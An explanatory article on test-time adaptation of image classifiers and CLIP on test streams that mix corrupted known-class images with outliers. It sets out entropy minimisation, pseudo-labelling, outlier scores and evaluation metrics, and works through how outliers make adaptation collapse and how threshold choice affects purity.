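# Adapting models on noisy test streams: why pseudo-labels fail when outliers are mixed in, and what thresholds and noise detectors can do

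## What is a noisy test stream, and how does a model adapt to it?

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It is needed because a classifier's accuracy tends to fall when its inputs stop resembling its training images, and in most deployments nobody is available to label the new ones.

For example, a vehicle's camera might send frames to a classifier with classes for cars, trucks and motorcycles. The long sequence of frames it sends over one foggy morning is the test stream. Most frames show ordinary vehicles blurred by fog, but one shows a flamingo and a few show only a wet leaf stuck to the lens. The model should classify the foggy vehicles and learn from them, since the next frame will probably be foggy too. It should reject the flamingo and leaf frames, which means assigning them no class, and they should not change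 its parameters. If the leaf hides only a corner of the frame and a truck is still recognisable, the frame is a damaged picture of a truck and should be classified as one. The flamingo and leaf examples come from *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers to study such streams. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene, with familiar vehicles in fog or motion blur alongside obstacles absent from training.

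An outlier is an input that belongs to none of the known classes. A stream is noisy if it contains outliers and clean otherwise, even if every frame is foggy.

### Updating on unlabelled batches

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method that most later work extends or uses as a baseline. It adapts a network's normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Before the stream starts, Tent discards the means and standard deviations from training and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model.

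Test images then arrive in batches of 64 in the ImageNet experiments and 128 elsewhere. For each batch, every normalisation layer computes new means and standard deviations from its images during the forward pass, and the model outputs its final predictions. Tent next computes a loss from those predictions alone and takes one small gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower it. The update first affects predictions on the next batch.

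Wang and colleagues update so little because the parameters are all that remains of the training data at this stage, and they worried that altering all of them could make the model diverge from what it had learned. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that update prompts, small adapter modules, the inputs themselves or, at the extreme, every parameter.

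How can a loss come from predictions with no labels? A classifier produces one raw number per class, its logits z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. The entropy of the prediction measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With three classes, the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.11, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has about 0.80, and an even split has the maximum, about 1.10. Tent minimises the average entropy of the batch, which pushes the model towards more confident predictions. This would be a poor objective for a single image, because the model could satisfy it by putting all the probability on the top class. Tent relies on every image in the batch sharing the same few scales and shifts.

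The other common method is pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own prediction as the true label. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes both methods in one notation, with a "teacher" network that supplies labels and a "student" network that trains on them. A hard pseudo-label is the teacher's top class i, and the student's loss is −log pᵢ, where p is the student's set of probabilities. A soft pseudo-label is the teacher's whole set of probabilities q, and the loss is −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ. If the teacher is the student itself, updated at every instant, then q equals p and the soft pseudo-label loss becomes the entropy of p. Entropy minimisation is therefore pseudo-labelling with soft labels that change whenever the model is updated.

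If the logits could move freely, a step that lowers the entropy H would raise the logit of every class whose probability exceeds exp(−H) and lower the others. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) that cut-off is about 0.45, so the top class gains and the other two lose. A hard pseudo-label also raises the top class and lowers the rest. The two methods differ most on very uncertain inputs. An even prediction produces no entropy gradient, while a hard label pulls strongly towards whichever class happens to be on top. This is one reason people who use hard labels usually train only on predictions above some confidence threshold. Rusak and colleagues point out that this can throw away a large part of the data.

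The approach works well on clean streams. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with artificial corruptions, Wang and colleagues cut the error at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from updating the means and standard deviations, which alone cut the error to 17.3%. Pseudo-labelling reached 15.7%. In those runs the model adapted to the test set before answering. On the much larger ImageNet-C, where the model answered as the images came in, Tent reached 44.0% error, against 49.9% for updated statistics alone. Tent can also fail without outliers. Self-made labels help when most of them are right at the start, but a model trained on handwritten digits and moved to photographs of house numbers started with 71.3% error, and adapting raised it to 79.8%.

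### Classifying with CLIP

Many of the later experiments use CLIP, a model that needs no training on the task at hand. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption land close together in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes how to use it as a classifier. One writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and encodes it once. CLIP then encodes each new image and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector (the cosine of the angle between the two). To change the task, one changes the list of class names. Because the list has no entry for "none of these", CLIP matches every image to some known class. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language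 Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree classified as a bird. The paper defines an unknown class as one that is not on the list, even if CLIP saw it in training. A flamingo is therefore an outlier for a vehicle classifier even if CLIP's training data held thousands of flamingos.

CLIP still needs adaptation because it is much less accurate on corrupted or restyled images than on ordinary ones. Sreenivas and Biswas (2024) give this as a reason for adapting it in *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models*.

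### Five vocabularies for one distinction

Papers on this problem share little terminology. "Out-of-distribution", or OOD, can mean any input unlike the training data, so it covers both the foggy car and the flamingo. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, keep the term but divide it into weak and strong OOD. Gong and colleagues reasonably avoid using it for outliers, since the purpose of test-time adaptation is to adapt to OOD inputs. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) and *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) refer to covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the classes the same, and prefix "cs" to both kinds of sample. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, call the samples clean and noisy.

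| Used by | Known-class sample | Outlier | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | weak OOD | strong OOD | "OOD" alone covers both |
| Gong and colleagues | benign | noisy | "noisy" includes images altered by an attacker |
| Hu and colleagues | csID | csOOD | outliers carry corruptions too |
| Sreenivas and Biswas | desired | undesired | "desired" depends on the chosen class list |
| Cao and colleagues | clean | noisy | "clean" says nothing about image quality |

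The word "noise" can describe both corrupted samples and outliers. A car photo covered in sensor grain is a corrupted sample, and the model should still label it a car. A frame of random pixels is an outlier.

All of these terms mark the same difference, between corrupted samples and outliers. A corrupted sample belongs to a class the model knows and carries information about the new conditions, so the model should learn from it. An outlier belongs to none of the known classes, so any label the model assigns is wrong, and training on that label teaches the model an error. But the model's predictions can look similar for both. Wang and colleagues found that entropy rises steadily with the severity of corruption, so they treated high entropy as a sign that there is something to adapt to. People who build outlier filters treat it as a sign of an outlier. Hu and colleagues warn that the model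 can be uncertain about badly corrupted known-class samples and confident about outliers. A strict filter therefore discards the foggiest images of cars, which the model could learn the most from, while a loose one lets in outliers such as flamingos, and enough of those can leave the adapted model worse than the frozen original.

### Scores for telling outliers apart

Every filter starts from a score, a number that should be higher for known-class samples than for outliers. A threshold then turns the score into a decision to accept or reject. (How to set the threshold is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

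The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which is the softmax confidence defined above. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established it as the baseline, but noted that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. It can be higher on average for known-class samples than for outliers and still be 0.9 for a particular outlier. Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest and, unlike the maximum softmax probability, should be higher for outliers.

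Energy goes back a step, to the logits:

E = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here T is a temperature, usually 1. This score is also expected to be higher for outliers, so *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) takes its negative and rejects an input when that falls below the threshold. Energy retains information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on plant diseases, gives this as the reason to prefer energy. For example, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) yield the same probabilities, with 0.79 on the top class, but their energies are −2.2 and −12.2. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, energy can reflect that difference where softmax confidence cannot.

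Another family of scores measures distance in the network's feature space. Li and colleagues represent each class by a single vector, called a prototype, and score an image by one minus its highest cosine similarity to any prototype, so outliers should score high. Their prototypes come from the original training classes, which an operator may not have. Hu and colleagues instead use the classifier's weight vector for each class. They compute the score with a reference copy of the model whose learnable parameters never change, so the score does not drift as the working model updates.

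For CLIP the standard choice is the maximum concept matching score, or MCM, from Ming and colleagues. It applies a softmax to the cosine similarities sₖ between the image and the class texts, and takes the largest result:

MCM = maxₖ exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

This score has the same form as the maximum softmax probability, but the argument for it is different. Training an ordinary classifier drives the correct logit far above the others, and softmax then exaggerates the gap for outliers as well. CLIP's similarities are close together. An outlier tends to be about equally similar to every class text, whereas a known-class image is slightly more similar to one of them, and the softmax magnifies that small difference. Ming and colleagues prove that, assuming an outlier's similarities are nearly uniform, the softmax score with a large enough temperature τ never lets more outliers through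 than the raw similarity would.

The temperature τ also sets the scale of the MCM score. Suppose there are ten classes, one with a similarity of 0.28 and the other nine with 0.20. The MCM score is 0.107 at τ = 1, barely above the 0.1 that an even split would give, but 0.997 at τ = 0.01. An MCM score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature and the number of classes, and a threshold that works for one setting can be useless for another.

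### Building a noisy stream in the laboratory

Nobody has a large road-camera recording with its outliers labelled, so researchers assemble streams from existing datasets. They mix a dataset of the known classes with another that has no classes in common, which supplies the outliers. Gong and colleagues, for example, shuffled 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images together with 10,000 frames of random noise. They also ran versions where the outliers were CIFAR-100 images (other everyday objects, the "near" case), handwritten digits (the "far" case) or images built by an attacker. Li and colleagues also used equal numbers of known-class samples and outliers in their main experiments. Li and Shelhamer (2026) did the same in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, making outliers half of every batch, and then tried other proportions and stretches of outliers only.

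Test streams differ in what they measure, depending on how they are built. Li and Shelhamer apply the same corruptions to the outliers as to the known classes, so a filter can't succeed merely by separating blurred images from sharp ones. Cao and colleagues cover 44 pairs of datasets, with birds, cars, food, pets and ImageNet as the known classes, but many of their known-class images are ordinary uncorrupted photographs, so their streams test outlier detection more than adaptation to corruptions such as fog. Sreenivas and Biswas send images one at a time, which rules out any method that needs a batch, and vary both the share of outliers and the speed at which the corruption changes. An even split between known classes and outliers, such as vehicles and flamingos, is a convenience of the benchmark, and a real road would have far fewer outliers.

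### Measuring the result

Li and colleagues and Cao and colleagues use the same three measures. AccS is the share of known-class samples that the model both accepts and classifies correctly, so a foggy car that it wrongly rejects counts as an error. AccN is the share of outliers that it rejects. AccH is their harmonic mean:

AccH = 2 · AccS · AccN / (AccS + AccN)

With ImageNet as the known classes and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife and plant photographs, as the outliers, Cao and colleagues report an AccS of 54.01% and an AccN of 86.53% for frozen CLIP. The AccH, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is 66.51%, while the plain average would be 70.27%. People use the harmonic mean because it sits closer to the weaker number. A model that rejects everything has an AccN of 100% and an AccS of zero, so its plain average is 50% but its AccH is zero. A model that accepts everything also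 has an AccH of zero. On corrupted CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report that a frozen model with no detector has an AccS of 70.6%, with AccN and AccH both zero. Adding a detector, with house numbers as the outliers, gives an AccS of 60.9%, an AccN of 86.4% and an AccH of 71.5%. AccS fell by almost ten points because the detector rejected images that the model would have classified correctly.

Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Gong and colleagues report accuracy on known-class samples, with no penalty for failing to reject outliers. Li and Shelhamer use the plain average of known-class accuracy and the outlier rejection rate, which gives Tent without any filter 42.63% on a stream where its AccH would be zero. They also show how much the threshold alone can change a result. A version of Tent with separate updates for suspected outliers reaches 84.65% known-class accuracy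 when the threshold is set to favour that measure, but it then rejects almost no outliers. When the threshold is set for the best average, the same method's known-class accuracy is 65.22% and it rejects 89.54% of outliers.

Two further measures evaluate the score itself, without requiring a choice of threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class sample scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. It is 100% if the score separates the two groups perfectly and 50% if the score is random. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class samples, so lower is better. It can be high even when the AUROC looks excellent. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known ones, Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.48% for MCM and an FPR95 of 32.58%.

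Results on these measures support the claim that CLIP needs its own kind of score. On ImageNet, averaged over four outlier datasets, Cao and colleagues found that MCM had an AUROC of 90.77% and an FPR95 of 42.74%, while energy had 79.57% and 82.21%. Corruption can also make known classes and outliers much harder to tell apart. Li and Shelhamer tested a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs mixed with equally corrupted pictures of related but unknown objects. Before any adaptation, its AUROC was 43.5%, which is worse than guessing because a random outlier outscored a random known-class image more often than not.

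## Why does adapting on such a stream make the model worse?

A classifier with K outputs spreads all its probability over the K known classes, so it has to give an outlier one of those K labels. If a flamingo appears in front of the vehicle's camera, the model might give it a 0.70 probability of being a truck. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling both raise that probability. The harm comes mostly from the effect on later frames, because the update changes parameters that the model uses on all of them, including the frames of foggy trucks.

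The update also changes how the model scores later outliers. Suppose there are three classes, and the model trains only on images whose softmax confidence exceeds 0.65. An outlier with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) passes this filter, while another with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) does not. One entropy-minimising step on the first outlier's logits, with a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use), raises its confidence to 0.79. If the shared parameters move the second outlier's logits by the same amounts, its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and the model trains on it too. Each outlier that passes makes it easier for similar ones to pass, and the model gets no true labels to correct the error.

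### Which outliers pull hardest?

With entropy minimisation, how much an outlier affects the update depends on how uncertain the model's prediction is.

Start from the entropy H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. When the logit zₖ changes, every probability changes with it, because softmax makes them add up to one:

∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ(1[j = k] − pₖ)

Here 1[j = k] equals 1 when j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. The chain rule gives

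∂H/∂zₖ = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) · pⱼ(1[j = k] − pₖ) = −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, since the probabilities add up to one and Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ is −H. The two terms in pₖ cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a negative entry below means that the logit goes up.

| Prediction | Entropy | Gradient for each logit |
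|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.09 | −0.069, 0.035, 0.035 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.80 | −0.312, 0.162, 0.150 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | −0.090, 0.045, 0.045 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the top entry is −0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.802) = −0.312. At a uniform prediction, log pₖ equals −H for every class, so the bracket is zero. At full certainty, the bracket for the top class is log 1 + 0 = 0, and the other entries are zero because those classes have probability zero. The pull is strongest between these extremes. If the other classes share the remaining probability equally, it peaks at a top probability of about 0.77 with three classes, 0.67 with ten and 0.57 with a thousand.

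This is awkward for filters. A confidence threshold removes the nearly uniform outliers, which would hardly have moved the model under entropy minimisation. The outliers that pass are the moderately confident ones, which pull hardest. (Removing the nearly uniform outliers helps more with hard pseudo-labels, which do pull on them.)

The formula gives the gradient only with respect to the logits. The gradient on the parameters also depends on how strongly those parameters affect the logits of a particular image. An image of a foggy truck and one of a flamingo produce the same logit gradient if both get the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The derivation shows which predictions affect the update most, but measuring the damage requires an experiment.

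### One model, three diets

Cao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They adapted CLIP in three ways that differed only in which samples they used for updates. The first used only samples that truly belonged to the known classes, which requires labels that are unavailable in deployment. The second used samples that passed a filter based on the MCM score and an adaptive threshold. The third used every sample. Each test stream mixed CIFAR-10 images, which supplied the known classes, with an equal number of outliers from one other dataset (house numbers, textures or one of two scene collections).

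They did this for three methods. Tent updates the normalisation parameters of CLIP's image encoder. SoTTA, Gong and colleagues' method, updates only on the samples with the most confident predictions. TPT (test-time prompt tuning) makes 64 altered copies of an image, adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of the predictions, and restores the original prompt before the next image. The figures are percentages averaged over the four outlier datasets.

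| Method | Updated on | AccS | AccN | AccH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | nothing | 82.64 | 91.07 | 86.47 |
| Tent | known-class only | 90.28 | 88.81 | 89.34 |
| Tent | filtered | 88.69 | 70.19 | 77.78 |
| Tent | everything | 84.76 | 59.91 | 69.41 |
| SoTTA | known-class only | 89.87 | 89.92 | 89.71 |
| SoTTA | filtered | 89.73 | 84.47 | 86.88 |
| SoTTA | everything | 89.52 | 82.23 | 85.50 |
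| TPT | known-class only | 85.45 | 91.52 | 88.20 |
| TPT | filtered | 80.90 | 91.52 | 85.72 |
| TPT | everything | 84.38 | 79.40 | 80.92 |

Tent scored 89.34% when it adapted only on known-class samples and 69.41% when it adapted on everything. Both versions trained on the same known-class samples, so the outliers account for the drop. The filtered version is a little harder to interpret, because its filter also discards some good known-class samples. But it is the version someone could deploy, and it ended almost nine points below the model that never adapted.

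Almost all of Tent's drop in performance is in rejecting outliers. Its accuracy on known classes (AccS) stayed above that of frozen CLIP even when it trained on everything, so someone who checked only that measure would conclude that adaptation had worked. The AUROC confirms that the scores themselves deteriorated when outliers were mixed in. Frozen CLIP had an AUROC of 94.60%, and Tent reached 96.79% when trained only on known-class samples, but it fell to 87.10% with the filter and 78.59% without it. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the outliers, filtered Tent reduced the AUROC from 85.11% to 46.39%, which is worse than guessing. This sort of reversal is expected from the feedback loop.

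Starting with an accurate filter doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the loop. Frozen CLIP rejected 98.39% of the house numbers, its best result on any of the four outlier datasets, yet filtered Tent rejected only 52.90% over the whole stream. With textures, which frozen CLIP rejected less reliably, filtered Tent's rejection rate fell only from 91.82% to 88.48%. A plausible guess is that pictures of house numbers look alike, so an error on one carries over to the rest, while textures vary more. The order of the images doesn't explain the house-number result, since Cao and colleagues repeated the test with five random orders and got an average rejection rate of 54.02%.

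The TPT rows need careful reading because TPT restores the prompt for each image, so an update affects only that image. In the version that used true labels, the updates therefore raised confidence on known-class images but not on outliers. The labels themselves helped separate the two groups, which probably explains part of the gain over frozen CLIP. For Tent and SoTTA, the labels can help only indirectly, through what the model learns.

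### The three stages of collapse

Cao and colleagues investigated how filtered Tent went wrong by tracking the gradients in the last normalisation layer of the image encoder. They used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the outliers. The gradients from known-class samples shrank gradually, then stayed fairly steady. Those from outliers were much larger for most of the run, often ten times as large. So a few outliers can outweigh many more known-class samples in the same batch.

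They divide the run into three stages:

1. The filter works well, and only a few outliers slip through. Their gradients are already large.
2. The outliers' scores rise and the filter becomes less reliable, so more of them enter the updates. Their gradients stay large and performance declines.
3. The model has overfitted to the outliers. Their gradients shrink, and the score can barely tell them from known-class samples.

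The entropy formula is consistent with this sequence. CLIP is confident about most CIFAR-10 photographs, so their gradients are small, while an outlier that barely passes the filter is likely to fall in the confidence range where gradients are large. Once the model becomes nearly certain about the outliers, their gradients vanish too. The model can also become more confident on all inputs at once, for instance by enlarging its feature vectors.

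Gong and colleagues had seen the last part of this in 2023 on an ordinary image classifier. When they minimised entropy on an even mix of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and random noise, the gradient norm of the noise images dropped quickly while accuracy on the known classes deteriorated. An operator who watched only the gradient norm could mistake this for successful convergence.

The three stages describe one method on one pair of datasets, and other collapses may not follow the same timetable. The textures, for example, barely triggered a collapse.

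### Outliers also distort the statistics

Outliers can also do damage without any training step. In a network with batch normalisation, every image in a batch affects the mean and standard deviation used to normalise all the others.

Suppose that in one channel of such a layer, known-class images produce values with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while frames of random noise have a mean of 5 and the same variance. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3 and a variance of 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. Normalisation should turn a known-class value of 1 into 0, but here it gives −0.89, and it shrinks the differences between known-class images to less than half their proper size. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. A filter that only selects which images to train on cannot prevent this, because the distortion occurs during the forward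 pass that produces the scores.

Outliers cause the same problem for some methods that work in the feature space. These methods estimate the distribution of test features and adjust the model until that distribution matches the one from training. If the estimate includes outliers, the model aligns the wrong distribution. In 2023, Li and colleagues identified this as one of two causes of failure, along with the forced labels.

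Gong and colleagues' experiments from that year help separate the two effects, because they included a version that updated the batch statistics but took no gradient steps. These are their accuracies on known-class samples from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, averaged over 15 corruptions.

| Outliers in the stream | Frozen model | Updated statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
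| Other everyday objects | 57.7 | 76.6 | 74.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 57.7 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 57.7 | 54.8 | 52.1 |

With random noise, updating the statistics causes most of the drop in accuracy. When only the statistics are updated, accuracy falls from 78.4% on the clean stream to 54.8%, which is below the frozen model. Tent's gradient steps add 2.6 points on the clean stream but subtract 2.7 on the noisy one. With everyday objects, updating the statistics accounts for less than two points of the drop, and most of Tent's decline comes from its gradient steps. Tent remains well above the frozen model there, as it does with handwritten digits.

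More elaborate methods also lost accuracy. CoTTA, which averages the model's weights and predictions to make updates more stable, fell from 82.2% on the clean stream to 54.8% with random noise. EATA, which weights samples by their entropy, fell from 82.4% to 36.0%. Hard pseudo-labels did especially badly on ImageNet-C, where accuracy fell from 30.5% on the clean stream to 3.4% with random noise. The frozen model reached 14.6% and updating only the statistics gave 12.8%, so in that case the false labels clearly did additional harm.

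Li and colleagues found that updating the statistics can help. They gave every method the same outlier detector and compared 19 combinations of known classes and outliers. On CIFAR-10-C with random noise, updating the statistics raised AccH from 81.36% to 85.11%, whereas Gong and colleagues had found that it hurt. The two teams used different networks, batch sizes and measures, and neither isolated the reason for the disagreement. These conflicting results don't justify a general claim that noisy batches ruin the statistics.

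The two papers' findings on gradient steps mostly agree. Tent's AccH on that stream was only 32.77%, and its accuracy on known classes had fallen to less than half the frozen model's. Across the 19 combinations, Tent beat the frozen model in nine, but it beat updated statistics alone in just one of them (synthetic images as training data, real photographs as known classes and random noise as outliers). So in most of Tent's wins over the frozen model, the gain came from the updated statistics, and the entropy steps reduced it.

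These results also show that the outliers hardest to filter need not be the most harmful. CIFAR-100-C images look much more like CIFAR-10-C than random noise does, and the frozen model rejected fewer of them. Yet with CIFAR-100-C outliers in the stream, Tent beat the frozen model by 70.12% to 61.67%.

The version of CLIP that Cao and colleagues used normalises each image separately, so an outlier can't distort the statistics of the other images in its batch. This may be one reason Tent's known-class accuracy held up there but collapsed in some of the 2023 experiments. The score still fell because the gradient steps changed parameters that all images share.

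### Resetting the model or letting the changes accumulate

If harm builds up from one update to the next, restoring the original model after every image should stop it. Sreenivas and Biswas tested prompt tuning with and without this reset. With ImageNet-C as the known classes and handwritten digits as the outliers, frozen CLIP had an AccH of 41.43%. TPT, which resets the prompt after each image, had 42.21%. Without the reset, AccH fell to 6.19%. With house numbers as the outliers, the version without resets had an AUROC of 11.38%, meaning that an outlier outscored a known-class image in about 89% of pairs.

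Longer exposure to each corruption also made the accumulating version worse. On a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits, its AccH was 60.62% when the corruption changed every 100 images, but 34.88% when it changed every 1,000. The resetting version's AccH rose from 61.33% to 63.24%.

Outliers may not be the only cause of these drops, because continuously updating a model from single images is fragile even without them. Sreenivas and Biswas also adapted CLIP to CIFAR-10-C one image at a time with no outliers in the stream. A learning rate of 0.01 caused a severe drop in accuracy whichever parameters they updated. Updating the full network left accuracy at about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, at every learning rate they tried. They also argue that text prompts are poorly suited to continuous updating, since CLIP uses the encoded class texts as its classifier.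 Changing them for one image alters the definition of every class.

The effect also depends on the network. With MaPLe, a variant of CLIP with learned prompts in both encoders, the accumulating version reached 42.81% on ImageNet-C mixed with handwritten digits, slightly better than the resetting version's 39.92%. Another prompt-tuning method did much worse without resets on the same network, reaching 27.14% compared with 41.32% with them.

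Results with a smaller batch size also suggest that the effects of updates accumulate. When Cao and colleagues ran filtered Tent on CLIP with one image per update instead of 64, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 streams rose from 84.39% to 91.84%. On noisy streams, its AccH fell from 77.78% to 13.66% because it rejected only 7.46% of outliers. Updating after every image means 64 times as many steps, which probably helps explain why both the benefit and the damage were larger.

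Resetting prevents accumulation, but it also keeps the model from using what it learned from one foggy frame on the next, which is much of the reason for adapting. In Cao and colleagues' measurements, TPT took about three times as long per image as frozen CLIP and used more than five times the memory. Even with resetting, an update can raise the score of the outlier it trains on. With the filter in place, TPT beat frozen CLIP on only one of the study's 11 known-class datasets, the one with pets.

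### When filtered adaptation still beats the frozen model

Adapting on a noisy stream sometimes helps. On those 11 datasets, with equal numbers of known-class samples and outliers, filtered Tent had a higher average AccH than frozen CLIP on three, and filtered SoTTA did on six. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, filtered SoTTA scored 68.34% and frozen CLIP 60.61%. The type of outlier can also affect which model does better. On CIFAR-10, filtered Tent scored lower than frozen CLIP overall but higher when the outliers were textures, at 89.13% against 86.73%.

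Many of these known-class images were ordinary photographs, so adaptation may have had little to offer. This fits the ImageNet results, where even Tent updates on true known-class samples alone left AccH slightly below that of frozen CLIP. But Cao and colleagues also tested mildly corrupted images, and filtered Tent did no better. On ImageNet-C, its AccH was 22.79%, against 57.91% for frozen CLIP. These tests are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because their outliers were house numbers and wildlife photographs, which had also done the most damage to Tent in the main experiments on the same classes.

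The share of outliers probably matters most. On clean streams, with the filter still on, Tent had a higher AccS than frozen CLIP on all 11 datasets. Its AccH was higher than frozen CLIP's on eight datasets with 25% outliers, three with 50% and none with 75%. On CIFAR-10, Tent's AccH fell from 88.66% with 25% outliers to 77.78% with 50% and 42.93% with 75%, while frozen CLIP's stayed between 86% and 87%. The headline losses may overstate the danger on an ordinary drive, where outliers are much rarer, but they may be about right for a camera with a leaf stuck to its lens.

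A better filter can reverse the result even at 50%. When Cao and colleagues selected Tent's training samples with a separately trained noise detector, its average AccH on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.78% to 93.79%, slightly above the 93.34% they got from the same detector with a frozen classifier.

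## How does the choice of threshold affect pseudo-label errors?

A filter that compares scores with a threshold can wrongly accept an outlier, such as the flamingo, or wrongly reject a known-class sample, such as a truck in thick fog.

Training on an accepted outlier makes the model more confident in a false label. Li and Shelhamer measured this on a stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs that included stretches of only outliers. The adaptation loss fell by an average of 0.0182 on outliers and 0.0035 on known-class samples, although individual changes varied by much more than either average.

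The effect of a wrongly rejected sample depends on what the method does with its rejects. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, write the usual designs as a single loss, where H is the entropy of a prediction:

L = Σ H (over accepted samples) − α · Σ H (over rejected samples)

If α is zero, the method ignores the samples it rejects, so rejecting the foggy truck loses only the information it carried. If α is positive, the method also trains the model to be uncertain about those samples. This is right for the flamingo but wrong for the truck, because the model becomes less confident about a class it should recognise. Lee, Lee and Lee tested UniEnt, the method from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed with corrupted textures,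 and found that it trained the model to be uncertain about more than half of the known-class samples.

A system can also use a threshold to decide which inputs to refuse to classify, and this threshold may need a different value from the one that selects inputs for training. A vehicle's classifier could still adapt well if it left half of the trucks out of its training, but it shouldn't refuse to classify half of the trucks on the road.

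### How pure are the accepted samples?

Purity is the share of accepted inputs that really are known-class samples. It depends on three quantities: the share of known-class samples that the filter accepts (a), the share of outliers that it accepts (b), and the share of outliers in the stream (π). Out of all inputs, the filter accepts (1 − π)a known-class samples and πb outliers, so

purity = (1 − π)a / [(1 − π)a + πb]

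The same relationship is easier to see as odds. The odds that an accepted input is a known-class sample are

[(1 − π) / π] × (a / b)

The first factor depends only on the stream and the second only on the filter. A filter that accepts known-class samples at five times the rate of outliers multiplies the odds of known-class samples to outliers by five, whatever the starting odds.

Suppose known-class scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and outlier scores with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then about 92%, close to frozen CLIP's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 streams described earlier. A threshold of 1, halfway between the means, accepts 84.1% of known-class samples and 15.9% of outliers. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers these rates to 50% and 2.3%.

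| Outliers in the stream | Purity at threshold 1 | Purity at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 90% | 37% | 71% |

With the same threshold of 1, almost all accepted samples belong to known classes when the stream has few outliers, but most are outliers when 90% of the inputs are outliers. Raising the threshold to 2 considerably improves purity (the share of accepted samples that belong to known classes) on streams with more outliers. However, it discards half of the known-class samples on every stream, including the one where purity was already 98%.

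The filter can also reject more known-class samples than outliers. At a threshold of 1 and an outlier share of 10%, the rejected known-class samples make up 14.3% of the stream and the rejected outliers only 8.4%, so about 63% of the rejected samples are from known classes. This hardly matters if the method discards them. If it trains the model to be uncertain about them, most of that training is wrong, even though 98% of the accepted samples are from known classes.

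### The best threshold moves with the mix

One way to choose a threshold t is to minimise the total share of inputs that the filter puts on the wrong side. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the filter wrongly rejects a share Φ(t − 2) of known-class samples and wrongly accepts a share 1 − Φ(t) of outliers. The total error is

E(t) = (1 − π) Φ(t − 2) + π [1 − Φ(t)]

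Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 − π) φ(t − 2) = π φ(t)

where φ is the bell curve itself. At the best threshold, therefore, an input with exactly that score is equally likely to be a known-class sample or an outlier. The ratio φ(t − 2)/φ(t) simplifies to exp(2t − 2), so

exp(2t − 2) = π / (1 − π)

t = 1 + ½ ln[π / (1 − π)]

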